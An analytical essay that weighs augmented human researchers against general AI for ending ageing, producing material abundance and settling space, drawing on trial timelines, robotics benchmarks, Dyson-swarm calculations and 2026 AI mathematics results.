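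Replacing organs requires the least understanding of ageing, because a surgeon can replace a kidney without knowing why it failed. Human donors are scarce, so companies edit the genes of pigs to make their organs more acceptable to the human immune system. In 2025 a man from New Hampshire lived with a pig kidney for nearly nine months before surgeons had to remove it. Ending heart disease would add four years to American life expectancy, and even an unlimited supply of perfect hearts would probably add no more than that. Surgeons also can't use transplants to replace an ageing brain, because that would replace the person.

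### What is short of ideas and what is short of time

Finding the right targets depends mainly on having the right ideas. Sinclair thinks ageing comes largely from cells losing the epigenetic information that controls which genes they use, and that much of this loss is reversible. If he is right, one family of treatments might be enough to treat most of ageing. *Hacking Aging* offers some support for a single cause, since the incidence of diseases such as cancer and stroke doubles at about the same pace as the death rate. But separate parts of the body could also wear out on similar schedules, because natural selection does little to protect any of them in old age. In that case, researchers would need many treatments.

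Delivery also needs new ideas. The first eye patients each received about 200 billion virus particles. Gene therapies for muscle diseases, which have to reach the whole body, use around 100 trillion per kilogram of body weight. For an adult, that is tens of thousands of times the eye dose. Some patients given these therapies have died of liver failure. The immune system also learns to recognise the virus, which makes it hard to give a second dose.

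Safety testing takes time however good the ideas are, since a tumour may appear only years after treatment. Treatments also have to be extremely safe. If one gave everyone the death rate of a 20-year-old but killed one person in 1,000 each year, life expectancy would be about 550 years instead of 1,200. To be reasonably sure that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case.

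Proving that a treatment works is quicker if the effect is large. A five-year trial in 70-year-olds needs about 6,800 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a drug that cuts their death rate by a fifth, but only about 850 if the drug halves it. If a treatment gave people in their early eighties the death rate of 20-year-olds, doctors would know within a year, because about 58 of every 1,000 untreated people would die, compared with about one of every 1,000 treated. They would still have to wait to see whether the benefit lasted. So, as Amodei argues, better ideas can save time even at the trial stage.

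### Ten-year cycles and ageing clocks

Partial reprogramming shows how long one round of human testing can take. The mouse result came in 2020, and the first patient followed in 2026. Doctors will follow participants for up to five years, according to FindATrial's *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*. The last results of this small first trial will therefore arrive in the 2030s. If each cycle takes ten years and depends on the results of the one before, only five cycles fit in fifty years.

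The table below assumes that death rates double every eight years of age, and that each cycle produces a treatment that cuts death rates by a quarter at every age. The last column shows the cut per cycle that would keep a person's risk of death from rising as they age.

| Length of a cycle | Cycles in 50 years | Extra life expectancy | Cut needed to keep risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 | 17 years | 58% |
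| 5 years | 10 | 33 years | 35% |
| 3 years | 16 | 53 years | 23% |

A cut of a quarter each time would be enough for de Grey's escape velocity with three-year cycles, but would fall far short with ten-year cycles. The main hope of shortening the cycles is a biomarker, a measurement that doctors could use after a year or two to estimate how much longer a treatment would help people live. Regulators already accept some such measurements. They can approve a drug for lowering blood pressure, because long trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

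Ageing clocks are the leading candidates for a quick test of whether a treatment slows ageing. In 2013 Steve Horvath built one that estimates a person's age from chemical tags at 353 places in their DNA, with a typical error of less than four years. Newer clocks also predict illness and death. But a measurement can predict death without showing whether a treatment works. For example, people with high levels of HDL cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks, and the drug torcetrapib raised HDL by about 70 per cent. Pfizer stopped its trial of 15,000 patients in 2006 because more people were dying on the drug than without it.

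Today's clocks also disagree. In a two-year trial of eating less, one clock indicated that participants were ageing 2 to 3 per cent more slowly, while two others showed no clear change. Reprogramming alters the kind of chemical tags that many clocks measure, so it might lower a patient's measured age without improving their health. To validate a clock, researchers need treatments that lengthen life and trials long enough to prove it, so at least the first cycle has to be slow.

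### Would trial and error take generations?

Some people who favour general AI think human trial and error would take generations to cure ageing. They argue that an old body has so many failing parts that each treatment will only reveal the next weakness, and that no human doctor could track thousands of interacting variables. Nobody can observe what kills treated people at 130 until some of them reach that age, which is 70 years away for someone who is now 60. They think superintelligent AI could predict the effects of treatments, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for them to fail.

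The objection is weaker if treatments can extend life before a cure is complete, because each improvement would give people more time to wait for the next. Researchers can also run many trials at once. If each of 50 treatments had a 5 per cent chance of working, and each trial took ten years, testing them one after another would take 200 years, on average, to find the first success. Testing all 50 together would find at least one within ten years about 92 per cent of the time. Parallel testing mainly takes money and volunteers. It helps less with combinations, because ten treatments can make 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations overall, and someone has to decide which are worth testing.

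Narrow AI already helps with such choices. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised language model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In laboratory cells, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain markers of reprogramming as the originals did. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target and a drug for a fatal lung disease, and had a candidate in about 18 months, but took several more years to get results from a trial of 71 patients. Nobody has shown that a model can predict what a new drug will do to a whole person over ten years. Ordinary researchers can use these programs too, so the benefits would arrive without augmentation.

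### What augmented researchers could speed up

Augmented researchers would help most with finding targets, designing delivery methods and choosing combinations, where a good idea can save years of failed experiments. They could also design better trials and perhaps work out which ageing clocks measure causes of ageing. They could do little to shorten the follow-up that trials need, unless they found treatments so effective that small, short trials were enough.

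Augmented researchers might contribute most by reducing the number of failed drugs. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. Suppose a cure needs five successes in a row, one in each ten-year cycle, and researchers test ten candidates per cycle, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success. The chance of all five cycles succeeding would be about 12 per cent. If augmented researchers understood ageing well enough to raise each candidate's chance to one in two, that figure would exceed 99 per cent. Some evidence suggests that knowledge improves the odds. In a 2024 analysis in *Nature*, drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence supported their targets.

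Ordinary researchers could achieve almost as much in this example by testing 50 candidates per cycle, which would raise the chance of five successful cycles in a row to about 97 per cent. But ageing may be much harder to treat than the diseases most drugs target. If each candidate had only a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance of five successful cycles in a row would be below 1 per cent, even with 50 candidates per cycle. More volunteers and money could then do little without better ideas, so the case for augmented researchers would be strongest. Augmented researchers would still need the full fifty years, unless their treatments worked well enough to shorten the trials.

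## Material abundance and the settlement of space

Researchers need to discover a cure for ageing only once, and doctors can then use it on everyone. But people or machines have to produce every house, meal and hour of nursing, so ending scarcity takes labour as well as ideas. Augmented researchers would supply ideas, such as a better battery or a cheaper way to build, but almost no extra labour, because higher intelligence does not make a person faster at work such as laying bricks.

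Post-scarcity is a state in which very little human labour can meet everyone's material needs. Cutting a 40-hour week to 15 hours without reducing output would require machines or better methods to replace 62.5 per cent of today's work. Cutting it to one hour would require them to replace 97.5 per cent, including much of the work that is hardest to automate.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Economic growth has not brought this about so far, although the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that it would. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would have a standard of living four to eight times as high, and that a 15-hour week would satisfy their wish for something to do. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only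 by being ahead of their neighbours. He expected growth to satisfy the absolute needs, but thought the relative ones might be insatiable.

Keynes was right about growth. By 2022, US output per person was 7.3 times its 1930 level, according to Econlib. But working hours fell less than he predicted. In *The 15-Hour Week*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) finds that British men averaged about 48 hours of paid work a week in 1931 and still about 35 in 2011, although output per person had grown fivefold. Government Executive (2016) reports that the US working week stopped shrinking around 1970 and stayed just below 40 hours for nearly five decades.

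People gained free time, but mostly at the end of their lives. A 20-year-old British man in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5 per cent of his remaining waking hours in paid work. By 2011 that had fallen to 22.8 per cent, mainly because men were living much longer after they retired. Crafts points out that they have to save for those years, which is one reason they keep working long hours until they retire. If ageing were cured, few people could save enough in 40 years of work for a retirement of 1,000 years, though those who stayed healthy could go on working.

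British workers in 2011 could have produced the living standard of 1931 in about seven hours a week, a fifth of their actual hours, but they evidently wanted more. Crafts lists the usual explanations: new goods create new wants, advertising changes tastes, people try to keep up with one another, and when wages rise, people give up more pay for each hour off.

American growth since 1930 is a discouraging precedent for the idea that augmentation would end scarcity by speeding up growth. By the idea production function, even ten million augmented researchers would eventually make technology only about 4.4 times as good as it would otherwise have been. American output has already grown by more than that since 1930, and Americans still work nearly 40 hours a week.

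### Why some things stay expensive

Better ideas hold the most promise in energy. Solar panels cost about 90 per cent less than in 2010, and cleverer physicists might make fusion power practical. But panels are now only a small part of the price of an American rooftop system. Most of the rest goes to installation, permits, other equipment and finding customers.

American farmers receive about 16 cents of each dollar that people spend on food. The rest pays for processing, transport, shops and restaurants, so even if augmented biologists invented crops that cost nothing to grow, food would be only about 16 per cent cheaper.

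With housing, the obstacle is often political. In expensive cities, much of the price of a home is the price of land on which the owner is allowed to build, and existing residents often oppose more building. A brilliant architect can't change that by designing a cheaper house. Better construction methods would still help, because by official figures American builders produce less per worker than they did in 1970.

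Care is the hardest of the four to make cheap. Suppose factory workers become ten times as productive and their wages rise tenfold. Nursing homes then have to pay about ten times as much, or their staff will leave for the factories, but a nurse can still give only one hour of care in an hour. Measured in factory goods, care has become ten times as expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. It doesn't make people poorer, because their own wages have risen too. But unless a machine can do the caring, an average worker still has to work about an hour to buy an hour of care from another average worker, however advanced the factories are.

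Some goods would stay scarce even with perfect machines. Only one family can own the best house on a bay, and only a few students can attend the most exclusive university. Keynes's relative needs are for goods like these. Material abundance can therefore mean plenty of food, energy, housing and care, but it can't mean everyone gets whatever they want.

### What robots can do in 2026

Because labour is the main shortage, a good household robot might do more for abundance than many better gadgets. Robots are also the clearest case where ideas could replace labour, since one working design can be used in millions of machines.

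The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that companies installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in operation to 5 million, or only 152 for every 10,000 employees. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed movement in a place that engineers have arranged for them, so they are of little use in a kitchen.

Humanoid robots look much more versatile than they are. This summer one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) explains that running and dancing are relatively easy because the floor stays still. Useful work means handling objects that bend, slip or break, and robots are much worse at that.

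In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 tasks for robots, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich. Within three and a half months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them, far sooner than Holson expected. But its robot succeeded only 52 per cent of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. Staff taught it to turn a sock inside out by guiding it through the task for about eight hours. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, which includes making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, the newsletter Understanding AI could find nobody who had announced a solution to any of them.

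Robots are also getting better at working in unfamiliar places. In September 2026 Figure reported that its robots had completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes where nobody had trained them, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The same kind of model completed only 9 per cent without Figure's data on human behaviour. These are the company's own results, but the difference suggests that more data could still bring large gains.

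Chinese factories get better results by giving robots narrow tasks. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that separates pieces of fabric with a 97 per cent success rate, but only for one type of product and fabric. Its maker expects the robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. Another robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker. But the fabric robot's maker says such machines cannot yet run a whole production process without people.

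Longer jobs are difficult because mistakes accumulate. In January 2026 a Figure robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions. Figure called it the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed on its own (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). If each action had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only about 54 per cent of the time. At the same pace, an eight-hour shift would contain about 7,300 actions, and a robot that was 99.9 per cent reliable on each action would still make about seven mistakes. A robot can tolerate more mistakes if it can recognise and correct them.

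The price of robots is a smaller obstacle. A research robot cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s, and a Chinese equivalent now costs about $50,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. If it worked 4,000 hours a year for five years, it would cost $2.50 an hour. At a quarter to a tenth of human speed, it would do an hour of human work for $10 to $25, before repairs, electricity and breakages. A robot that worked at human speed would be cheaper than human labour in any rich country.

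The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If one robot replaced one worker, replacing 62.5 per cent of their labour would take about 2.25 billion robots. At $50,000 each, they would cost roughly what the world produces in a year. The world could afford this over a few decades, so if the robots worked, the need for capital would not delay abundance for long.

### How far narrow AI could take them

A robot with narrow AI can do a job that stays the same from day to day. But Understanding AI argues that conventional machines have already taken over most of the individual tasks worth training a robot extensively to do. The remaining work is mostly small, varied jobs. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, one company had to retrain its robot for each new item on the shelves, whereas a person could pick up an unfamiliar box without training.

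General ability seems most necessary when a job takes hours and the plan has to change along the way. A plumber who opens a wall and finds rotten wood has to decide what to do next, and may have to explain it to the owner. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, thinks robot companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes, and expects companies that make general-purpose AI to work out how to plan longer jobs. This would be a problem for people who want to do without general AI, because the robots' ability to plan those jobs would come from the research they want to stop.

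Large language models, which fit neither category well, can already control robots. Hindustan Times reports that Astra, OpenAI's latest large language model, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm, although OpenAI didn't design it to interact with the physical world. A ban on general AI that covered such models would probably slow robotics.

People could do the planning instead. Some companies already have workers in low-wage countries watch over small fleets of delivery vehicles, and the company 1X offers buyers of its home robot remote help with difficult chores. If each robot needed help for three minutes in every hour, one person could look after at most 20 robots, and somewhat fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. Human labour would fall by up to 95 per cent without general AI. This would be far more than enough for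 Keynes's 15-hour week, if the robots could do nearly all kinds of work and stopped safely when unsure.

Ending scarcity requires robots with far better hands, touch and common sense than today's, but probably not general AI. Augmented researchers could help a great deal, because robotics lacks ideas as well as data. But ordinary engineers are making rapid progress and may finish much of the work before a child conceived today is old enough to join them.

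Output per person in the US is more than three times the world average, even after adjusting for price differences. Poorer countries could therefore become several times richer with existing designs, if they had the capital, institutions and political stability to use them. In rich countries, a shortage of labour limits care and many other services, while politics limits housing.

### A base that depends on Earth

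Settling space requires the same kinds of machines in much harsher environments, where human labour is far more expensive. The requirements depend on the goal. A base can rely on supplies from Earth, a self-sustaining settlement has to survive without them, and expansion to other stars would take people or machines too far from Earth to get any practical help.

People can already live in space. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000. NASA spends about $3 billion a year on the station, which usually has a crew of seven, so each resident costs more than $400 million a year, not counting what other countries pay.

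Launch costs have fallen steeply. The space shuttle carried cargo to low Earth orbit for about $54,500 a kilogram, and SpaceX's reusable Falcon 9 does it for roughly $3,000. SpaceX hopes its larger Starship will be far cheaper. Reaching the surface of the Moon costs much more. Astrobotic, which flies small payloads there, has advertised $1.2 million a kilogram. At that price, delivering the 650 or so kilograms of packaged food an astronaut needs each year would cost nearly $800 million. Large landers should reduce the cost greatly.

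A lunar base does not seem to require greater intelligence than people have now. Unenhanced engineers landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969 and later cut launch costs by more than 90 per cent. No one has walked there since 1972, mainly because governments stopped paying. NASA received more than 4 per cent of US federal spending in the mid-1960s and now receives less than half of 1 per cent. Private demand is weak too, because people have no business or family to visit on the Moon, as airline passengers do at their destinations. A base lacks capital and political commitment, and augmented engineers would help mainly by making it cheaper.

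### A settlement that could survive alone

A settlement on Mars would be self-sustaining if its people could survive after ships from Earth stopped coming. They would have to recycle their air and water, grow their food, protect themselves from radiation, raise healthy children and make everything they used.

Recycling is the most advanced of these. The space station recovers about 98 per cent of its water but only about half of the oxygen from the carbon dioxide the crew exhale. Nearly all its food comes from Earth. In 1991 eight people began a two-year stay sealed inside Biosphere 2 in Arizona. Oxygen fell from 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent within 16 months, partly because soil microbes consumed it, and the managers had to pump in more. In 2018 Chinese volunteers finished 370 days in a sealed laboratory in Beijing that reportedly recycled about 98 per cent of its materials.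 Small crews can therefore live in a nearly closed system, but no one has supported a town this way for decades.

Radiation is mostly an engineering problem. The Curiosity rover measured about 0.67 millisieverts a day on the surface of Mars. A settler who stayed in the open would reach NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts in about two and a half years. A few metres of soil over the houses would block most of it. A spacecraft is harder to shield, and six months in space adds about 330 millisieverts.

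Even enhanced humans couldn't work out how Martian gravity affects health by thought alone. Mars has 38 per cent of Earth's gravity, and no person has spent more than about three days in any gravity between Earth's and weightlessness. In weightlessness, astronauts lose 1 to 1.5 per cent of the bone in their hips each month if they don't exercise enough. No one knows whether a pregnancy would go normally on Mars or whether a child would grow up healthy there. Researchers could breed mice in a rotating laboratory in orbit, but to learn about human children they would eventually have to wait about 20 years for some to grow up, and augmentation wouldn't shorten that wait.

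The largest gap is in industrial capacity. Iceland has nearly 400,000 people, breathable air and cheap energy, yet it imports its cars, microchips and most of its medicines. A Martian town would need pumps, bearings, drugs and electronics to keep its inhabitants alive, and a missing part could be fatal because ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months.

The last few per cent of self-sufficiency matter, as a rough calculation shows. If a million settlers each used 10 tonnes of material a year and made 95 per cent of it themselves, they would still import 500,000 tonnes. At today's $3,000 a kilogram, just lifting that into Earth orbit would cost $1.5 trillion a year. If they made 99.9 per cent, it would cost $30 billion a year. They would still not be self-sustaining, because the last 0.1 per cent would probably be the things hardest to make, such as microchips.

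Augmented engineers could contribute more to this settlement than to a base. They might design a simpler industry that used fewer materials, or small factories that could each make thousands of different parts. Labour would then be scarce, because a million people would have to do work that billions share on Earth. Robots that could mine, build and repair with little supervision would relieve that shortage and help make goods plentiful on Earth too. The settlers would also need large investments for many years from people on Earth who might never get their money back.

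### Six hours of sunlight

Expansion to other stars sounds like the most distant goal, but Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation with one solar system's resources could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. If reaching other galaxies is fairly easy, aliens from millions of galaxies could already have come here. The plan has five steps:

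1. Machines set up one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw material into space.
2. Factories turn half of the material into solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury. The growing cloud of collectors is called a Dyson swarm.
3. When the swarm is complete, it powers huge electromagnetic guns that fire probes at other galaxies.
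4. Each probe coasts for millions or billions of years, slows down with a rocket, lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself.
5. The copies build another swarm and send probes to the other stars in that galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years. The work would go this fast because the collectors would power the building of more collectors. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square kilometre of collectors would supply about 3 gigawatts. If a tenth of that power went to lifting material, the machines could raise enough in five years to make about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Six rounds of growth at that rate would produce more than enough collectors to surround the Sun. If the area only doubled every five years, the job would take about 275 years, which is longer than a human lifetime but still very short on a cosmic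 scale.

The six hours in the title are the time needed to collect the energy for the launch. In the version with fusion rockets, each probe weighs 15 tonnes and travels at 80 per cent of the speed of light, so launching one requires 9 × 10²⁰ joules. Two probes go to each of 762 million galaxies, which brings the total to about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. If the swarm turns a third of that into useful power and half of that power is lost in the guns, collecting enough takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

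| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch weight | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the energy | Time if the payload weighs 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

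The last two columns differ so much because of the payload, the part of the probe that copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it weighs 30 grams, including its computer and arms. They take their upper limit of 500 tonnes from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas. Their main support for the 30-gram figure is that an acorn, which can weigh one gram, grows into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil and air that its ancestors adapted to over millions of years, whereas the payload would have to build an industry from bare rock. Nobody has built a machine of any size that can do this.

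If a rocket carries its own fuel, each extra gram of payload requires much more fuel. To slow down from 80 per cent of light speed using fusion, a probe must be about 450,000 times as heavy as its payload, and this ratio rises exponentially as the engine becomes less efficient. In MIRI's *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), Sandberg says that with a 500-tonne payload, a fusion engine 45 per cent less efficient would lengthen the launch from 11,400 years to a billion. Magnetic sails might avoid much of the problem by braking against thin gas in the target galaxy.

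Dust is the other weak point. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. The plan therefore sends 40 of the fastest probes to each galaxy so that at least one is likely to arrive. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of the dust. Unless engineers found a way to shield them, reaching each of the most distant galaxies would take hundreds of trillions of probes if dangerous grains were ten times as common.

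Armstrong and Sandberg ask what known physics allows and do not forecast what will happen. They assume that people will develop self-copying machines and AI within the next few millennia. Their calculation shows that energy and raw material would not prevent expansion.

Reaching a nearby star would be a much smaller project. Voyager 1 would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest one, but a probe at a tenth of light speed would take 42. A one-tonne probe at that speed would have kinetic energy equal to about 0.4 per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year. Losses and braking would add a lot to that, but a civilisation could supply that much energy long before it had a Dyson swarm.

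### Whether the probes need general AI

Freitas's design required only basic AI, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow for programmed cells or modified animal brains in place of an ordinary computer. Sandberg suggests to MIRI that much less than general intelligence might be enough, because many animals build elaborate structures and navigate complicated surroundings without much general intelligence.

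People could help the machines at Mercury when they got stuck, since a signal from Earth takes between four and 12 minutes to arrive. But the finished swarm would cover 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. If all 8 billion people alive supervised it, each would be responsible for about 5 million square kilometres of collectors, more than half the area of the United States. The one-in-twenty supervision that is good enough for household robots would not work at this scale, so the machines would have to repair nearly everything themselves.

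Machines sent to another star could not get timely help from Earth. A question from the nearest star would take more than eight years to answer, and one from the Andromeda galaxy would take about five million. The designers would have to foresee every serious problem or build machines that could solve new problems for themselves, and such machines would look a lot like general AI.

The first may still be feasible, because a probe's job is limited. Asteroids everywhere consist of familiar elements and obey the same physics. No people would be nearby for the machines to injure, and most probes could fail as long as a few succeeded. Engineers could also test the machines on thousands of asteroids in the solar system and correct the design after each failure. Highly reliable automation might therefore be enough. Augmented designers would suit this task well, since they would do nearly all the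 thinking before launch. It would probably take a great many trials, each lasting as long as a machine needs to copy itself, which is 500 years in Freitas's design.

Sending people is harder than sending machines. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship with several couples, life support and a factory would also count as a self-copying probe. Its crew would provide general intelligence without any AI, but the ship would weigh thousands of tonnes, and the passengers would have to live together for generations. A small probe could instead carry frozen embryos, but a machine would have to raise the children after arrival. A machine that could bring up healthy, sane adults without human help would need nearly every ability that supporters of augmentation hope to avoid building into machines.

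Politics would matter too, even if the machines worked perfectly. A Dyson swarm would supply about six trillion times as much power as humanity uses now, and a 15-tonne probe at 80 per cent of light speed would carry far more energy than all the world's nuclear weapons. Few governments would want a rival to own either. But once energy is that plentiful, a single enthusiastic group could pay for the launch, so expansion wouldn't need everyone's support. Until then, the scarcest input is the intelligence needed to design machines that can copy themselves reliably. Those machines would supply the labour and most of the capital.

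## What general AI offers for the same goals

General AI could do intellectual work and, through robots, physical work, so in principle it could help with every part of ending ageing, creating abundance and settling space. Its biggest advantage over augmented people is that software is easy to copy. A researcher takes about twenty years to raise and train, and most of her skill dies with her. A company that has trained an AI can run as many copies as it has computers for, and each copy starts with all the original's skills. If the company trains a better version a few months later, it can replace every copy.

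In 2024 Amodei called this prospect "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that work at 10 to 100 times human speed and can control robots and laboratory equipment.

### The arithmetic of copying

A copy of a general AI wouldn't need sleep, so if it ran all week at ten times human speed, it would do as much thinking as 42 people with 40-hour jobs. At a hundred times human speed, it would do as much as 420. A million copies would therefore match 42 to 420 million ordinary researchers, even if the copies were no cleverer, while the world has only about 10 million researchers. Matching a million copies would take 420,000 to 4.2 million augmented people, if each did the work of 100 ordinary researchers.

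Having that many augmented researchers is conceivable, but their number could not grow as fast as the number of AI copies could. That growth matters because the idea production function implies that fast progress lasts only if research effort keeps multiplying.

The table shows how long a century's worth of progress would take. At the past rate of 1.65 per cent a year, technology becomes about 5.2 times as good in a century. The calculation starts with a million copies alongside today's 10 million researchers, sets λ/β at 1/3.1 throughout and leaves out time spent waiting for experiments.

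| Number of copies | λ | Time for a century's worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 million | 1 | 75 to 620 years |
| Doubles every year | 1 | 6 to 9 years |
| Doubles every year | 0.5 | 9 to 13 years |

Doubling every year is a demanding assumption. By the end of the period in the second row, there would be roughly 50 to 530 million copies, all needing chips and electricity. But no group of people could grow that fast, however much money was spent, because each new member takes two decades to grow up.

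### Amodei's forecast, then and now

Amodei arrived at a similar figure for biology by different reasoning. In 2024 he forecast 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, assuming that AI would do all of a biologist's work rather than only analyse data. It would choose the questions, invent methods of measurement, and run experiments through laboratory robots or tell people which ones to do. He also thinks most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so different copies of the AI could pursue hundreds of them at once. He is therefore open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, though he admits this may sound absurd. He describes all these figures as guesses.

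The five to ten years were originally to begin when powerful AI arrived. But in September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. That schedule is tight by his own estimate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he wrote that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. At that pace, a drug that entered the process in late 2026 would be approved in 2033 or 2034. Cures by 2031, the early end of his range, would have to come from drugs already in trials or from much faster approval.

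He also expects AI to help with approval, by producing drugs with larger effects and simulating some of the tests that researchers now do on animals and patients. He wants regulators to prepare rules for accepting such simulations, and early measurements in place of long-term results, which he considers particularly important for ageing. Otherwise, he warns, the number of new drugs will overwhelm the approval system. Augmented researchers would need the same reforms if their productivity came close to AI's.

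Some people think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei imagines AIs slightly smarter than the smartest humans for the whole period, without explaining why progress would stop there. If AI beat top human experts in 2027 and whoever was in charge went as fast as possible, the commenter would expect energy production to grow more than 10-billion-fold by 2035.

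This would be more than enough for abundance and for launching probes to other stars, but it is very hard to believe. Ten billion times humanity's present use is about a million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so nearly all the collectors would have to be in space. Even with the excellent self-copying machines it assumes, Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart would need about 25 years from its first square kilometre of solar panels to reach that level.

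### Mathematics

Until 2026, claims about AI geniuses were mostly predictions, but AI systems have since produced a good deal of original mathematics. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported progress on problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI said each advance cost under $2,000, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

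A much larger release in October gave some idea of the failure rate. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of them. If failures took as long as successes, the model used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per family, which is still very little for a research result.

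Some of the results were wrong, and the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Only about 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, saying this is how open science works (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). He also says the claim that a single AI agent solved problems in one attempt should be treated as unverified until other people can use the model (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

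The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had compiled the code dozens of times, run it through several independent checkers and confirmed that it proves the hypothesis itself rather than an easier statement. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲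 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he says he does not yet fully understand.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can solve problems that have defeated the ablest people. Supporters of strong augmentation want people at 7 SDs for the same purpose, but Claude helped to solve one such problem without the wait for augmented children to grow up. Nobody knows whether unaided mathematicians would have solved it in another century. People who want to avoid general AI also face an awkward choice, because Claude is a general-purpose language model, not a program built for number theory.

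### Why proofs come before cures

AI can test its ideas more easily in mathematics than in medicine. A model can try thousands of bad arguments, and the proof checker Lean will reject them all quickly and without harming anyone. A bad drug may take years to fail and can injure people in the meantime. Ageing research has no equivalent of Lean. The closest tools are ageing clocks, which estimate biological age but often give conflicting results.

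Even in mathematics, checking has limits. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that engineers use for flowing liquids and gases. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) also describes a 1,147-page proof that OpenAI is withholding while five physicists decide what to do with it. That proof concerns whether Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Many physicists don't much care, because the theory's predictions already match their measurements.

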